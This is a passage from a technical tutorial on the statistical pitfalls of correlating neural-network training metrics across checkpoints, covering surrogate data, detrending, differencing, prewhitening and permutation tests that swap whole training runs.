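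5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the order of the values stops changing.

The result is a reordering of the original values with nearly the original spectrum. These reorderings don't form a group, so the test isn't guaranteed to be exact. The small remaining error in the spectrum could also be enough to make a test reject. In a strongly autocorrelated example from Schreiber and Schmitz, the correlation between neighbouring values still differed consistently between the data and the surrogates, by more than two standard deviations, after many iterations. They recommend comparing a simple linear property, such as this correlation, between the data and the surrogates before running the real test.

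Taking differences between checkpoints before running the test can also lead to rejection when the underlying process is linear. A series that is an increasing function of a linear Gaussian series satisfies the null hypothesis, but its differences may not. Schreiber and Schmitz took the exponential of a linear series and then its differences over five steps, and the test rejected the null hypothesis at the 1% level. The differences of a metric such as accuracy, which levels off near its maximum, could lead to rejection for the same reason.

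### Ends that do not match

The Fourier transform treats the last checkpoint as a neighbour of the first, so surrogates keep the autocorrelation of the series joined into a loop instead of its ordinary autocorrelation. If the two ends differ, the loop contains a jump, which is made up of waves of every frequency with precisely aligned phases. Randomising the phases spreads the jump over the whole surrogate as fine jitter. This gives the surrogates more independent ups and downs than the original series, so their correlations with the other metric are generally too close to zero, and the test rejects too often.

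Schreiber and Schmitz measure the problem by comparing the squared jump with the total variation:

$$\gamma_{\text{jump}}=\frac{(y_1-y_n)^2}{\sum_{t}(y_t-\bar y)^2}.$$

In their example of 1,500 values from a smooth linear process, $\gamma_{\text{jump}}$ was only 0.45%, yet the jump dominated the high frequencies and made the surrogates visibly crinkled. For a ramp of 154 checkpoints, $\gamma_{\text{jump}}$ is 7.7%. A loss curve that starts high and ends low always has such a jump.

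The usual remedy is to trim the series until its ends match in both value and slope. In the 1,500-value example, trimming to 1,350 values removed nearly all of the jump. As with circular shifts, trimming cannot help when the loss falls steadily, and keeping only the final plateau would discard most of the learning. Tapering the ends or padding the series with zeros is standard for estimating a spectrum alone, but neither has worked for surrogates because the transform can then no longer be reversed properly.

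Surrogates can also be made without the Fourier transform, by shuffling the values and then swapping pairs, mostly keeping swaps that bring the ordinary autocorrelation closer to that of the data. Schreiber and Schmitz kept the first and last values in place and matched the first 100 lags. One surrogate took six hours on a 350 MHz computer, although a series of 154 values would take far less time on a modern machine. A steady trend is another obstacle for checkpoint series. If the values form a straight ramp and the ends are fixed, only the original order exactly matches the autocorrelation at lag 1, so no different surrogate can match it exactly.

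A series with matching ends can still produce false positives. Theiler and colleagues showed that tests for nonlinearity give them when a linear series stays correlated with its past for much of the recording. For this reason, they dismissed apparent evidence of nonlinearity in a dataset from a forecasting competition. Strongly autocorrelated checkpoint series may have the same problem.

### Unevenly spaced checkpoints

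The plain Fourier transform treats measurements as evenly spaced in time. If an analyst enters all 154 Pythia checkpoints, the first 512 steps, which contain 11 of them, count as about 7% of the run instead of less than 0.4%, so a rapid change in those steps looks slow.

A power spectrum implies a single autocorrelation at each lag for the whole series, which doesn't suit unevenly spaced checkpoints. Checkpoints one step apart are nearly identical, while those 1,000 steps apart may differ considerably, so no single value at lag 1 is right for both. The surrogates would mix the two spacings and misrepresent the autocorrelation throughout the series. The astronomical study *A statistically robust framework for detecting and classifying hysteresis patterns* also treats its measurements as evenly spaced, and it advises extra caution with p-values when they are not.

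The Lomb periodogram, the best-known method for estimating a spectrum from unevenly sampled data, has no inverse, so the analyst can't use it to turn a spectrum with random phases back into a series. Schreiber and Schmitz instead group pairs of measurements by the time between them, calculate the average autocorrelation in each group, and search for reorderings of the measurements that match these averages. They tried this on 538 measurements from a Greenland ice core, with each group covering a five-year range of time differences.

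Averaging over pairs of checkpoints at each lag would not help much with Pythia. Every pair less than 1,000 steps apart comes from the first 1,000 steps, so the averages at short lags would describe only the beginning of training. Dropping the ten early checkpoints is simpler. Interpolating the mislabelled checkpoint at step 116,000 is probably harmless in a correlation test, but Schreiber and Schmitz advise against interpolating before a test for nonlinearity, because interpolation can create nonlinear structure.

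### When the series changes its behaviour

A series without a trend can still be nonstationary. In *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity*, Timmer simulated a linear, noisy oscillation with a period of about 10 steps, whose amplitude rose and fell by up to 30% every 250 steps. This variation is hardly visible in a plot and barely alters the spectrum.

Timmer compared a simulated series of 8,192 values with 50 surrogates, using an estimate of the series' dimension as the statistic. The test clearly rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level, even though the process was linear. Varying the amplitude by 10% or 20% gave borderline results, and varying the period by 15% also gave a clear rejection. Because the calculation was slow, each setting used one simulated series instead of the usual thousands, but other series gave similar results. Non-stationarity alone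 can therefore cause a rejection.

Correlation tests have the same weakness. Suppose two unrelated metrics are pure noise over 144 checkpoints, but both fluctuate three times as much in the first quarter of training as afterwards. Their true correlation has a standard deviation of 0.127, because the few early checkpoints dominate it. The surrogates spread the fluctuations evenly over the run, so their correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.083. A nominal 5% test rejects about 20% of the time. (Harris has also simulated phase randomisation, along with a related method that uses wavelets.)

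A single spike has an even stronger effect. Schreiber and Schmitz added one large shock to a linear series, and the surrogates turned the spike into many small ones scattered across the series. The test then indicated nonlinearity at the 1% level. If the loss spikes once during training and another metric spikes at the same step, a correlation test would probably reject too, but the rejection would depend on one event. Schreiber and Schmitz consider a series with only one or a few such spikes unsuitable for studying how the spikes arise.

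### Surrogates that keep the trend

One response is to use a *truncated Fourier surrogate*, which keeps the slow part of the series by randomising only the phases of waves above a chosen frequency. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) extends this to a family of methods that randomise phases only within a chosen frequency band. The null hypothesis then includes the trend, so only the alignment of the randomised waves can count as evidence against that hypothesis.

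In the example of two noisy metrics with weak linear trends, keeping the ten slowest waves lowers the rejection rate from roughly half to about 6%, because the surrogates then share most of the trend. The two-ramp example still fails. The ten slowest waves contain 94% of a ramp's variance, and the faster waves that form the jump between its ends contain the other 6%. Those faster waves line up perfectly in the two real metrics but not in the surrogates. The surrogate correlations therefore average 0.94 and never quite reach 1, so the test still rejects.

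A higher cutoff keeps more of the slow waves, which protects against trends but leaves less variance to test. In an AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.95, the ten slowest of 77 waves contain more than 90% of the variance, so keeping them leaves less than a tenth to test. If two metrics are related mainly through slow changes, this test is likely to miss the relationship.

*Small-shuffle surrogates*, which Tomomichi Nakamura and Michael Small introduced in 2005, reorder values locally instead of using the Fourier transform. The analyst adds a random number to the position of each checkpoint and sorts the checkpoints by the result. If the random numbers have a standard deviation of 1, most values move by only a place or two, which preserves the trend but scrambles the order of neighbouring values. Nakamura and Small designed the method to test whether the short-term fluctuations in a series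 with a trend are independent of each other. Fluctuations in a checkpoint series are often autocorrelated, so rejecting that hypothesis would be little evidence of a relation with another metric.

Analysts can also model the non-stationary part explicitly. *Temperature fluctuations in a changing climate* (2017) made IAAFT surrogates from a stable period before warming began and added a fifth-degree polynomial warming trend to each one. Training runs rarely start with a stable period. Their final plateau might serve instead, but only if metrics fluctuate the same way there as they do while the model is still learning quickly.

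Schreiber and Schmitz used their pair-swapping method on 1,500 daily returns of a German bond future, whose volatility changes over time. Their surrogates kept the autocorrelation at lags of up to five days and the mean and variance in moving windows of 100 days. With the changing volatility included in the null hypothesis, they found no significant nonlinearity. The same approach could help with metrics that fluctuate more early in training, but the window must be much shorter than the run and still long enough to leave something to randomise.

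### IAAFT surrogates of a weight-norm log

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) applied IAAFT to training logs. They trained a small image classifier for 10,000 updates and recorded its weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the parameters, after each update. At update 4,000 they froze some layers, removed some weights or lowered the learning rate. In the control runs they left training unchanged or used larger batches.

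They split each log into windows of 1,000 values, treated every stretch of 20 consecutive values as a point in 20-dimensional space, and estimated the dimension of the set these points form. For each run, they divided the median estimate after update 4,000 by the median before it. The altered run had the lower ratio in 93% of pairs of one altered run and one control run.

To test whether the power spectrum could explain this, they trimmed up to 15% of each segment to reduce the mismatch between its ends, made two IAAFT surrogates per window, and repeated the comparison. The figure fell from 93% to 68%, with chance at 50%. The spectrum and the distribution of values therefore account for some but not all of the difference between altered and control runs.

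The null hypothesis is that, within each window, the weight norm has no structure relevant to the dimension estimate beyond its spectrum and distribution of values. This hypothesis concerns one metric before and after a change in training, so the 68% figure is not evidence about whether two metrics are related. The figure is also not a p-value, and two surrogates per window are too few to test a single window at the 5% level.

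The remaining difference may come from drift within a window rather than from nonlinear dynamics, because IAAFT destroys both. Another experiment by Karlov and Kravatskiy suggests that drift can have a large effect. They studied *grokking*, in which a model's accuracy on new examples rises long after it has fitted its training data. With 24 of 26 settings of their method, the dimension estimate dipped more deeply in every run that grokked than in any control run. After they subtracted a linear trend from the weight norm in each window, none of the 26 settings separated the runs this way.

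*Decomposing spectral and phasic differences in non-linear features between datasets* (2020) shows that a formal test of the before-and-after comparison generally fails if it makes surrogates for the earlier and later windows separately and uses the differences between them as the null distribution. Such a test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis for two series that have identical phases and differ only in their spectra.

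## Removing the trend before testing

Block, shift and phase methods rearrange an autocorrelated series in ways that largely preserve its autocorrelation. Econometricians usually remove the trend and autocorrelation first, then apply an ordinary test to what remains. If the residuals are close to white noise (independent values with a constant mean and variance), even free shuffling works.

### Prewhitening both series

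George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out the standard recipe in a 1970 textbook. The analyst takes differences between successive values until the series stops drifting, then fits a linear model that predicts each value from earlier values and earlier errors. In 1976 Larry Haugh turned this into a test of independence. He fitted a separate model to each series, correlated the two sets of residuals at every offset $k$ from $-M$ to $M$, and added up the squares:

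$$S=n\sum_{k=-M}^{M}\hat r(k)^2 .$$

If the series are unrelated, each $\hat r(k)$ has a variance of about $1/n$, so $S$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $2M+1$ degrees of freedom. With $M=5$, the test rejects at the 5% level when $S$ exceeds 19.7. For stationary linear series, the residuals are uncorrelated at every offset if and only if the original series are, so the null hypothesis still concerns the original metrics.

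The test in Hong's *Testing for independence between two covariance stationary time series* (1996) gives each offset its own weight and includes Haugh's test as a special case. According to Holgersson and Karlsson, Hong also lets the number of earlier values in the model grow with the length of the series, so the analyst doesn't have to know the right number in advance.

Two independent metrics stay independent if the analyst transforms each without using the other. Prewhitening can therefore cause false positives only by leaving autocorrelation or a trend in the residuals. If the model is right, very little of either remains. For an AR(1) series of 154 values with a coefficient of 0.95, the usual estimate of the coefficient is too low by about 0.025 on average. This error leaves a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.03, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 5.2%, compared with 66%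 when the original series is shuffled freely.

*Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) finds that fitting a model does not eliminate false positives when data are limited, and adjusts the test's degrees of freedom to the effective sample size. This does not contradict the more optimistic calculation above, which assumes that a first-order model is correct, because nobody knows the right model for a training metric.

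### Subtracting a line or a curve

Many checkpoint studies correlate the raw levels of two metrics. In *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, Wu and Summa (2026) tracked the size of the final-layer gradient in 25 image classifiers during training and found that its correlation with accuracy averaged −0.85. As a classifier learns, its gradients usually shrink and its accuracy rises, so these trends could produce much of the correlation.

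The simplest remedy is to fit a straight line to each metric and correlate the residuals. The null hypothesis is then that the deviations from the two lines are unrelated, assuming both trends are straight. In the two-ramp example there are no deviations, so the correlation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, though a computer may still return a number produced by rounding errors. In the example of two noisy metrics whose linear trends account for a quarter of their variance, detrending lowers the false-positive rate of free shuffling from about 90% to about 5%.

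Correlating the residuals from two lines is the same as calculating a partial correlation that controls for time. Analysts can control for other quantities too. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), which measures how strongly a training run responds to small disturbances, controls for learning rate and update size at ten checkpoints. The partial correlation between its sensitivity score and the growth of the disturbances is 0.692, with a p-value of 0.057. That p-value treats the ten checkpoints as independent, although the paper acknowledges that nearby checkpoints share history. If the learning rate follows a fixed schedule, controlling for it also removes a trend with the schedule's shape.

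A line fits most learning curves poorly. Suppose two unrelated metrics both follow $1-e^{-5u}$ plus white noise, where $u$ runs from 0 to 1 over training, and the curve and the noise each contribute half of each metric's variance. Removing a fitted line takes out 74% of the curve's variance. The arch that remains is the same in both metrics and gives their residuals a correlation of about 0.21, so free shuffling with 154 checkpoints still rejects about 75% of the time. Removing a quadratic instead takes out 96% of the curve's variance and lowers the rejection rate to about 7%. A quadratic would do worse on a curve with a sharper bend.

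Random walks are harder because they have no trend to fit. An analyst can still fit a line, but the residuals are not stationary. For a walk of $n$ unit-variance steps, their variance is about $2n/15$ at either end and about $n/20$ a quarter of the way through. Subtracting a line from each of two independent walks lowers the limiting standard deviation of their correlation only from 0.49 to about 0.37, so free shuffling of 154 values would still falsely reject independence about two thirds of the time.

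### Differencing

Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous checkpoint, so the null hypothesis is that the changes in the two metrics are unrelated. It turns a random walk into a series of independent steps, as an ordinary test requires, and a straight trend into a constant, which does not affect a correlation. Ji and colleagues use differencing for one of their comparisons in Pythia-1B.

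An exponential curve survives differencing. If $x_t=ar^t$, then

$$x_{t+1}-x_t=a(r-1)r^t,$$

which is the same curve multiplied by a constant. Two noiseless losses that decay at the same rate have a correlation of 1 before differencing and 1 after it, however many times the analyst repeats the step. Noise hides the problem in many real metrics, because differencing shrinks a slow curve and enlarges the noise. For the curve $1-e^{-5u}$ over 154 checkpoints, each change is only about 3% of the distance left to the final level. The curve makes up half the variance of the changes only if the standard deviation of the noise is about 2% of the curve's own. A loss averaged over a large test set could be that precise.

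Differencing a series that did not need it can create negative autocorrelation. The differences of white noise have an autocorrelation of −0.5 at lag 1, because each value enters one change with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. By the variance formula, this multiplies the variance of the correlation between two unrelated series of such differences by $1+2(0.5)^2=1.5$, which raises the false-positive rate of free shuffling to about 11%.

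Differencing can also remove a real relation. Suppose two metrics share a slow AR(1) component with a coefficient of 0.95, and each adds its own white noise with the same variance as that component. Their correlation is 0.5 in levels but only about 0.05 in changes, far below the significance threshold of 0.16 for 154 checkpoints. A nonsignificant correlation between changes is therefore weak evidence that two metrics are unrelated, especially if the proposed link is gradual.

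### Autoregression in a series that jumps

Subtracting $\phi$ times the previous value from each value is a compromise between keeping the levels and taking differences:

$$x_t-\phi x_{t-1}=(x_t-x_{t-1})+(1-\phi)x_{t-1}.$$

The right-hand side is pure noise for a true AR(1) series. If the metric instead jumps to a new plateau of height $h$, the right-hand side spikes to $h$ at the jump and then stays constant at $(1-\phi)h$.

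Harris tested prewhitening in simulated recordings of ten neurons over 200 trials, where the firing rates shifted gradually up or down at random times. Fitting a first-order autoregression reduced the slow trends but did not remove them, and a standard F-test on the residuals still gave too many false positives. When the behavioural variable alternated between two values, prewhitening turned it into a series of spikes at the switches, and the false-positive rate was less inflated. Harris accepts prewhitening in principle but argues that it must be extremely accurate before a test that assumes independence. Researchers have validated it for brain-imaging signals, which, unlike most recordings of single neurons, resemble filtered noise.

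Training metrics that improve abruptly have the same problem. Suppose two metrics with white noise are measured at 154 checkpoints, and both jump by ten times the noise's standard deviation at the same checkpoint in every run. They are independent by Harris's definition, but their changes between checkpoints have a correlation of about 0.25, entirely because of the jump, which is one of the 153 changes. A test that shuffles the changes freely therefore usually rejects the null hypothesis.

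### An artefact of a five-point moving average

Researchers sometimes subtract a moving average because it follows a trend of any shape. Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, found that this can create autocorrelation where there was none. Their method stops training on an example once its loss has settled, and it assumes that the noise in that loss is independent across epochs. They checked this assumption on an image classifier's losses from epochs 101 to 200.

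Subtracting a five-point moving average from white noise produces autocorrelations of −0.30 at lag 1 and −0.35 at lag 2. In one analysis, each example's losses had autocorrelations of −0.298 and −0.348 at those lags after the same filter was applied. These values looked like strong evidence against independence until the white-noise values were calculated.

Both numbers follow from the filter's weights. Subtracting the average of five neighbouring values from the middle one leaves

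$$u_t=-0.2e_{t-2}-0.2e_{t-1}+0.8e_t-0.2e_{t+1}-0.2e_{t+2}.$$

If $e$ is white noise with variance 1, the variance of $u$ is the sum of the squared weights, $0.64+4(0.04)=0.80$. The covariance between neighbouring residuals comes from sliding the weights by one place, multiplying those that overlap and adding the products:

$$0.04-0.16-0.16+0.04=-0.24.$$

Dividing −0.24 by 0.80 gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.30. Sliding the weights by two places gives $-0.16+0.04-0.16=-0.28$, and dividing by 0.80 gives a lag-2 autocorrelation of −0.35. The autocorrelations at lags 3 and 4 are 0.10 and 0.05, and those at longer lags are zero.

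Shoeb and colleagues repeated the check with a straight line. Subtracting a fitted line from 100 epochs of white noise leaves autocorrelations of only about −0.02, and the real losses gave −0.025 at lag 1 and −0.023 at lag 2. The choice of filter matters because their method sets its threshold from the variance of the second difference, $e_t-2e_{t-1}+e_{t-2}$, which is $6-8\rho(1)+2\rho(2)$ times the variance of the noise. This factor is 6 for independent noise and 6.15 for the autocorrelations measured after linear detrending, a correction of about 2.5%. Treating the earlier filter's artefact as real autocorrelation would have given about 7.7.

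The artefact also affects tests between two metrics. If an analyst subtracts a five-point moving average from each of two unrelated white-noise series, the variance of their correlation rises by 45%, and the false-positive rate of free shuffling goes from 5% to about 10%. With a window of $w$ points, the artificial autocorrelation at lag 1 is $-(w+1)/(w(w-1))$. A 51-point window reduces it to −0.02 but can follow only slow trends. Running the same filter on white noise of the same length, as Shoeb and colleagues did, is a quick check that every detrended analysis could include.

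### Ninety fine-tuning runs

*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, by Li, Fan, Yong and Tran, compares several ways of removing a trend from the same data. They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs for each of the 18 combinations. Each run lasted ten epochs and had 20 to 22 checkpoints. One metric was the accuracy gap, which is training accuracy minus validation accuracy. The other was the *gradient dispersion* of 128 training examples, which measures how much the distribution of the gradient over a set of parameters differs between examples. They expected dispersion to grow with the gap, as the model starts to fit details that help with only a few examples.

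The table gives the mean within-run correlation and the number of positive runs for this metric and for a version that compares only examples with the same label.

| Treatment of both series | All examples: mean correlation (positive runs) | Same label only: mean correlation (positive runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (90 of 90) | 0.78 (90 of 90) |
| Linear trend removed | 0.77 (89) | 0.71 (88) |
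| Quadratic trend removed | 0.47 (82) | 0.42 (79) |
| Logarithmic trend removed | 0.44 (79) | 0.41 (80) |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.59 (85) | 0.52 (86) |

If the runs are treated as independent, even 79 positive runs out of 90 would put the true proportion above about 0.79. This assumption is somewhat generous, because the five runs in each combination start from the same pretrained model and differ only in data order and the initial values of the newly added parameters. But the average correlation after linear detrending is positive in all 18 combinations, so that result does not depend on just a few of them.

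The more serious difficulty is that the correlation could be positive in 89 of 90 runs without any further relation between the metrics. Li and colleagues note that both curves level off during training, and removing a straight line from such curves leaves an arch in each. Removing a curved trend instead lowers the mean correlation from 0.77 to below 0.5, which suggests that a shared arch accounts for much of the linear result. The one-epoch changes have a similar weakness, because two curves that level off together both change quickly at first and slowly later. Li and colleagues say that the detrended correlations and the changes address a common dependence on time, but the quadratic and logarithmic rows are the better evidence. These rows support a link beyond a simple smooth trend in most runs, though they don't rule out a more complicated course that both metrics follow in every run.

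Some alternative explanations look unlikely. Li and colleagues chose which layers to monitor by looking for the strongest association on one of the six tasks, which could have biased the results. Without that task, the raw correlation is still positive in all 75 remaining runs, with a mean of 0.83. A coarser version of the dispersion, which records only how each gradient is divided among groups of parameters, does much worse. After linear detrending, its correlation is positive in 72 runs, with a mean of 0.39. A gradient metric measured during these runs therefore does not automatically produce a high count of positive correlations.

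Detrending can also reverse a result. In 15 runs on artificial data, the dispersion had a mean correlation of 0.83 with the gap in loss (validation loss minus training loss), and the correlation was positive in every run. After linear detrending, the mean correlation was −0.15, and only six runs had a positive one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's growing confidence, which can widen the gap in loss without changing any prediction. The detrended correlation with the accuracy gap stayed positive in 13 of the 15 runs.

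They also intervened on the gradients directly, which no detrending method can replace. Making the gradient magnitudes of different examples equal reduced the accuracy gap by a median of 0.5 percentage points when they began at the start of training, and by 11.8 points when they began once training accuracy had reached 87.5%. This fits their account. However, in a set of repeated runs, training accuracy fell by 5.4 points and validation accuracy by 1.0, so the gap narrowed mainly because the model fitted its training data less well.

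### Imperfect detrending before a shift test

Detrending can leave some autocorrelation in the residuals if the next test allows for it. Harris argues that even partial decorrelation cannot increase the false positives of the linear shift test, and may reduce them. The test still needs one of the series to be stationary. Differencing a stationary series, or filtering it with fixed weights, leaves it stationary, so the test's guarantee on false positives holds even if the filter was a poor choice. Fitting a line or an autoregression to the whole run is less safe, because every residual then depends on all of the run's data.

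Fitting the trend separately within each segment avoids this difficulty. The detrending then becomes part of the measure of association, which the analyst is free to choose. It also extends the test's protection from straight trends to quadratic ones. If $y$ has the trend $bt^2$, shifting it by $s$ gives

$$b(t+s)^2=bt^2+2bst+bs^2.$$

The last two terms form a straight line within the segment, so detrending removes them and leaves the same curve at every shift. If the rest of $y$ is stationary noise, the guarantee holds for the same reason as it does for a straight trend.

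The gain in power that Harris mentions can be large. Suppose the fresh noise in two AR(1) metrics with a coefficient of 0.95 has a correlation of 0.5. The metrics have a correlation of 0.5 when aligned and 0.475 when offset by one checkpoint, so chance can easily move the peak to another offset. After prewhitening, the expected correlation is 0.5 when aligned and zero at every other offset. With 116 checkpoints in the central segment, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only about 0.09, so the aligned correlation will almost always be the highest of the 39.

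None of this helps with two metrics that follow the same S-shaped curve in every run. Differencing turns each curve into a hump at the same checkpoint, and the humps match best when neither metric is shifted.

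## Swapping whole training runs

Even the linear shift test fails when unrelated metrics follow the same S-shaped curve in every run, but a second training run solves this problem. If $x$ from run 1 matches $y$ from run 2 as well as it matches $y$ from run 1, the match comes from something that happens in every run, so it isn't evidence of a link between the metrics.

The main argument for treating runs, and not checkpoints, as interchangeable is that runs differing only in their random seed have no natural order, so relabelling them changes nothing. The order of checkpoints matters, because the first model is untrained and the last is trained. Harris's definition of independence also concerns repeats of the whole experiment, so swapping runs tests independence in that sense directly. The analyst doesn't have to assume stationarity, choose a block length or model the trend.

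### The run-swapping test

Harris calls this method session permutation. For checkpoint series, it works as follows.

1. Train $S$ models that differ only in their random seed, and measure both metrics at the same checkpoints in each run.
2. Compute the association $V(x_s,y_s)$ within each run $s$ and add up the results.
3. Reassign the $y$ series among the runs, keeping each series whole, and compute the new total $\sum_s V(x_s,y_{\pi(s)})$, where $\pi(s)$ is the run that supplies $y$.
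4. Do this for all $S!$ assignments. The p-value is the fraction, counting the real assignment, whose total is at least as large as the real one.

The null hypothesis is that the two metrics' histories are independent and that the runs are exchangeable for at least one metric. Under this hypothesis, the test is exact by Hemerik and Goeman's condition, however autocorrelated the series are.

To see what happens to a shared trend, write each series as a curve common to all runs plus a deviation specific to that run: $x_s=f+a_s$ and $y_s=g+b_s$. If the association is the covariance over time, the total is

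$$\sum_s \mathrm{cov}(x_s,y_{\pi(s)})=S\,\mathrm{cov}(f,g)+\sum_s\mathrm{cov}(f,b_s)+\sum_s\mathrm{cov}(a_s,g)+\sum_s\mathrm{cov}(a_s,b_{\pi(s)}).$$

Only the last term depends on the assignment. The common curves add the same amount to every total, whatever their shape, so they cannot affect the p-value. If the totals use correlations instead of covariances, the common curves cancel only approximately, because each covariance is divided by two standard deviations, but the test is still exact.

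In the two-ramp example, every $x$ has a correlation of 1 with every $y$. All the assignments tie, so the p-value is 1 and the test does not reject. The same is true of two identical S-shaped curves.

If the common curves are much larger than the deviations, all the correlations are close to 1 and noise can obscure the differences between them. The analyst can subtract the average of all the runs from each series before computing correlations. This treats every run alike, so the runs remain exchangeable.

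In Harris's simulations of drifting neurons, this test gave evenly spread p-values when there was no relation, while the ordinary F-test was significant every time. Harris recommends at least five sessions. Four runs can give a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.042, but only if the real assignment shows a stronger relation than all 23 others. With three runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6.

### Perfect matches

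Yuan and Shou's *permute-match* tests can extract more evidence from the same few runs. They check whether each run's $y$ correlates more strongly with its own $x$ than with the $x$ of any other run. If this holds for every run, the data have a $y$-perfect match. An $x$-perfect match is defined the same way, with $x$ and $y$ exchanged.

If the metrics are independent, a $y$-perfect match has a probability of at most $1/S^S$. With all the $x$ series held fixed, the $y$ series are independent draws from one distribution, so each has the same probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_S$ of correlating best with the $x$ from run 1, run 2 and so on. The probability that every $y$ correlates best with the $x$ from its own run is the product $q_1q_2\cdots q_S$. Since $q_1,\dots,q_S$ sum to at most 1, the product is largest when each equals $1/S$, which gives $1/S^S$.

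This is smaller than $1/S!$ because several $y$ series can be matched to the same $x$. With three runs, there are 27 possible sets of matches, of which only six are one-to-one.

In the sequential version, the analyst decides in advance which metric to check first. A perfect match for that metric gives $p=1/S^S$. If only the other metric has a perfect match, $p=2/S^S$. If neither does, the analyst uses the ordinary run-swapping p-value. This fallback needs no further correction, because a perfect match guarantees that the real assignment beats all the others. The simultaneous version reports $2/S^S$ for a perfect match in either metric.

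| Runs | Smallest p-value, run swapping | Smallest p-value, sequential permute-match | Smallest p-value, simultaneous permute-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |
| 5 | 0.0083 | 0.00032 | 0.00064 |
| 7 | 0.0002 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000024 |

A Bonferroni correction for the 144 components of Pythia-1B requires seven runs for run swapping but only five for the sequential permute-match test.

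The permute-match tests can give lower p-values than run swapping, but they require a stronger assumption. The runs must be independent and identically distributed in both metrics, while run swapping only requires them to be exchangeable in one. Subtracting the average run from both metrics violates the stronger assumption, because the deviations sum to zero and so are not independent.

Yuan and Shou applied the sequential test to three ten-minute videos, each of a different group of ten young zebrafish, to test whether the fish swim faster when they face the same way. Speed appeared to fall over time in all three videos, and speed correlated positively with alignment even when the two came from different videos. But each video's speed correlated best with its own alignment, so $p=1/27$, or about 0.037. Run swapping alone could not have given a p-value below about 0.17.

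They arbitrarily chose to check speed first, but alignment also had a perfect match, so the order made no difference. The result was also significant for every video length they tried, from 20 seconds to ten minutes. A standard correlation test on the three pairs of time averages gave a lower p-value for the full videos, 0.003, but was significant at only about a third of the lengths.

### Activation geometry and run-to-run noise

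Studies of fine-tuning often compare a base model with one fine-tuned version and attribute the difference to the training method. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference varies when the training is repeated, in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They built a graph linking features that tend to be active together in the language model Qwen3-1.7B and kept the 10,000 strongest links. On a scale where 0 means identical links and 1 means none in common, supervised fine-tuning moved the graph by 0.057 to 0.061. Two fine-tuned models that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart.

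The effect of fine-tuning is about 18 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. Even so, Chen and colleagues prove that $k$ reruns cannot guarantee a p-value below $1/(k+1)$ if the only assumption is that the base model is exchangeable with the reruns. Four reruns give six pairwise distances, but the p-value is still 0.2. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later made 20, and all of them were further from the base model than any two were from each other, which gives a p-value of 1/21. They acknowledge that the exchangeability assumption is artificial, since every run starts from the base model.

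Comparing two training methods takes fewer runs. Each of four supervised fine-tuning runs moved the graph further than any of four runs of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If all eight runs were exchangeable, the probability that the two methods' ranges would not overlap is at most $2\cdot4!\,4!/8!=1/35$.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, shows that a relation found within runs may not hold between them. Truong trained small transformers on modular addition and computed 15 descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients. Within a run, the descriptors helped predict how a checkpoint would respond to a brief increase in weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.33 to 0.46,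 after accounting for the loss and the overall size of the weights.

Truong then used the descriptors to match checkpoints that would respond alike but came from different runs. Adding them to the loss and weight size reduced the average difference in response between matched checkpoints by 16.1%. To test this gain, Truong made placebo descriptors that kept the part predictable from the loss and weight size but swapped the rest between runs. The median gain across 100 placebos was 12.9%, and 30 of them did at least as well as the real descriptors. Most of the apparent gain therefore did not depend on which run the extra information came from.

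The failed placebo test is weak evidence that the descriptors carry no signal across runs. When Truong added an artificial signal, the test detected it reliably only at nearly eight times the strength measured in the real descriptors, so it could easily have missed a modest real signal.

### Differences between runs that mislead the test

Run swapping controls for what all runs have in common, but not for differences between runs. If two metrics both follow S-shaped curves that come earlier in runs that learn faster, each $x$ matches the $y$ from its own run best, and the test rejects independence. The histories are dependent by Harris's definition, since the timing of one predicts the timing of the other. But the dependence may come only from the speed of learning, which probably affects many other metrics too.

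Controlling for a third series $z$, such as the loss, is harder than it sounds. Swapping runs no longer works, because the loss may be related to both metrics even if they have no further connection. Harris proposes an approximate test that computes, for each run $i$,

$$G_i=\frac1S\sum_{j=1}^{S}\left[\rho(x_i;P_{ij}y_i)-\rho(x_j;P_{ij}y_i)\right].$$

Here $P_{ij}$ removes from $y_i$ everything that the losses of runs $i$ and $j$ can predict linearly, and $\rho$ is a correlation or other measure of association. $G_i$ is positive if what remains of $y_i$ matches its own run's $x$ better than it matches the other runs' $x$. The analyst then uses a t-test to check whether the average $G_i$ is zero. The test requires $G_i$ to have a roughly symmetric distribution, which is hard to check with only five runs.

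Swapping runs that used different settings can make the p-value misleadingly small. Suppose an analyst has ten runs, five at each of two learning rates, and both metrics respond strongly to the learning rate but are otherwise unrelated. Only one assignment in 252 keeps every $y$ with an $x$ from the same learning rate, so the p-value will be 0.004 or less. Swapping runs only within each learning rate avoids this problem and still leaves 14,400 assignments.

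Measurement conditions can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues originally built the base model's graph and most of the fine-tuned models' graphs on different types of GPU. The number of preference-optimised models outside the run-to-run range rose from none to two to all four as training got longer, which they attributed to the extra training. When they rebuilt the graphs on one type of GPU, the counts were three, one and three, so they withdrew that interpretation. In a run-swapping test, measuring both metrics on a different GPU for some of the runs could create a false match.

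All the runs can safely share a data order, because the effect of an unusual batch is then part of the common curve. If each run has its own order, that effect can count as evidence that the metrics are related.

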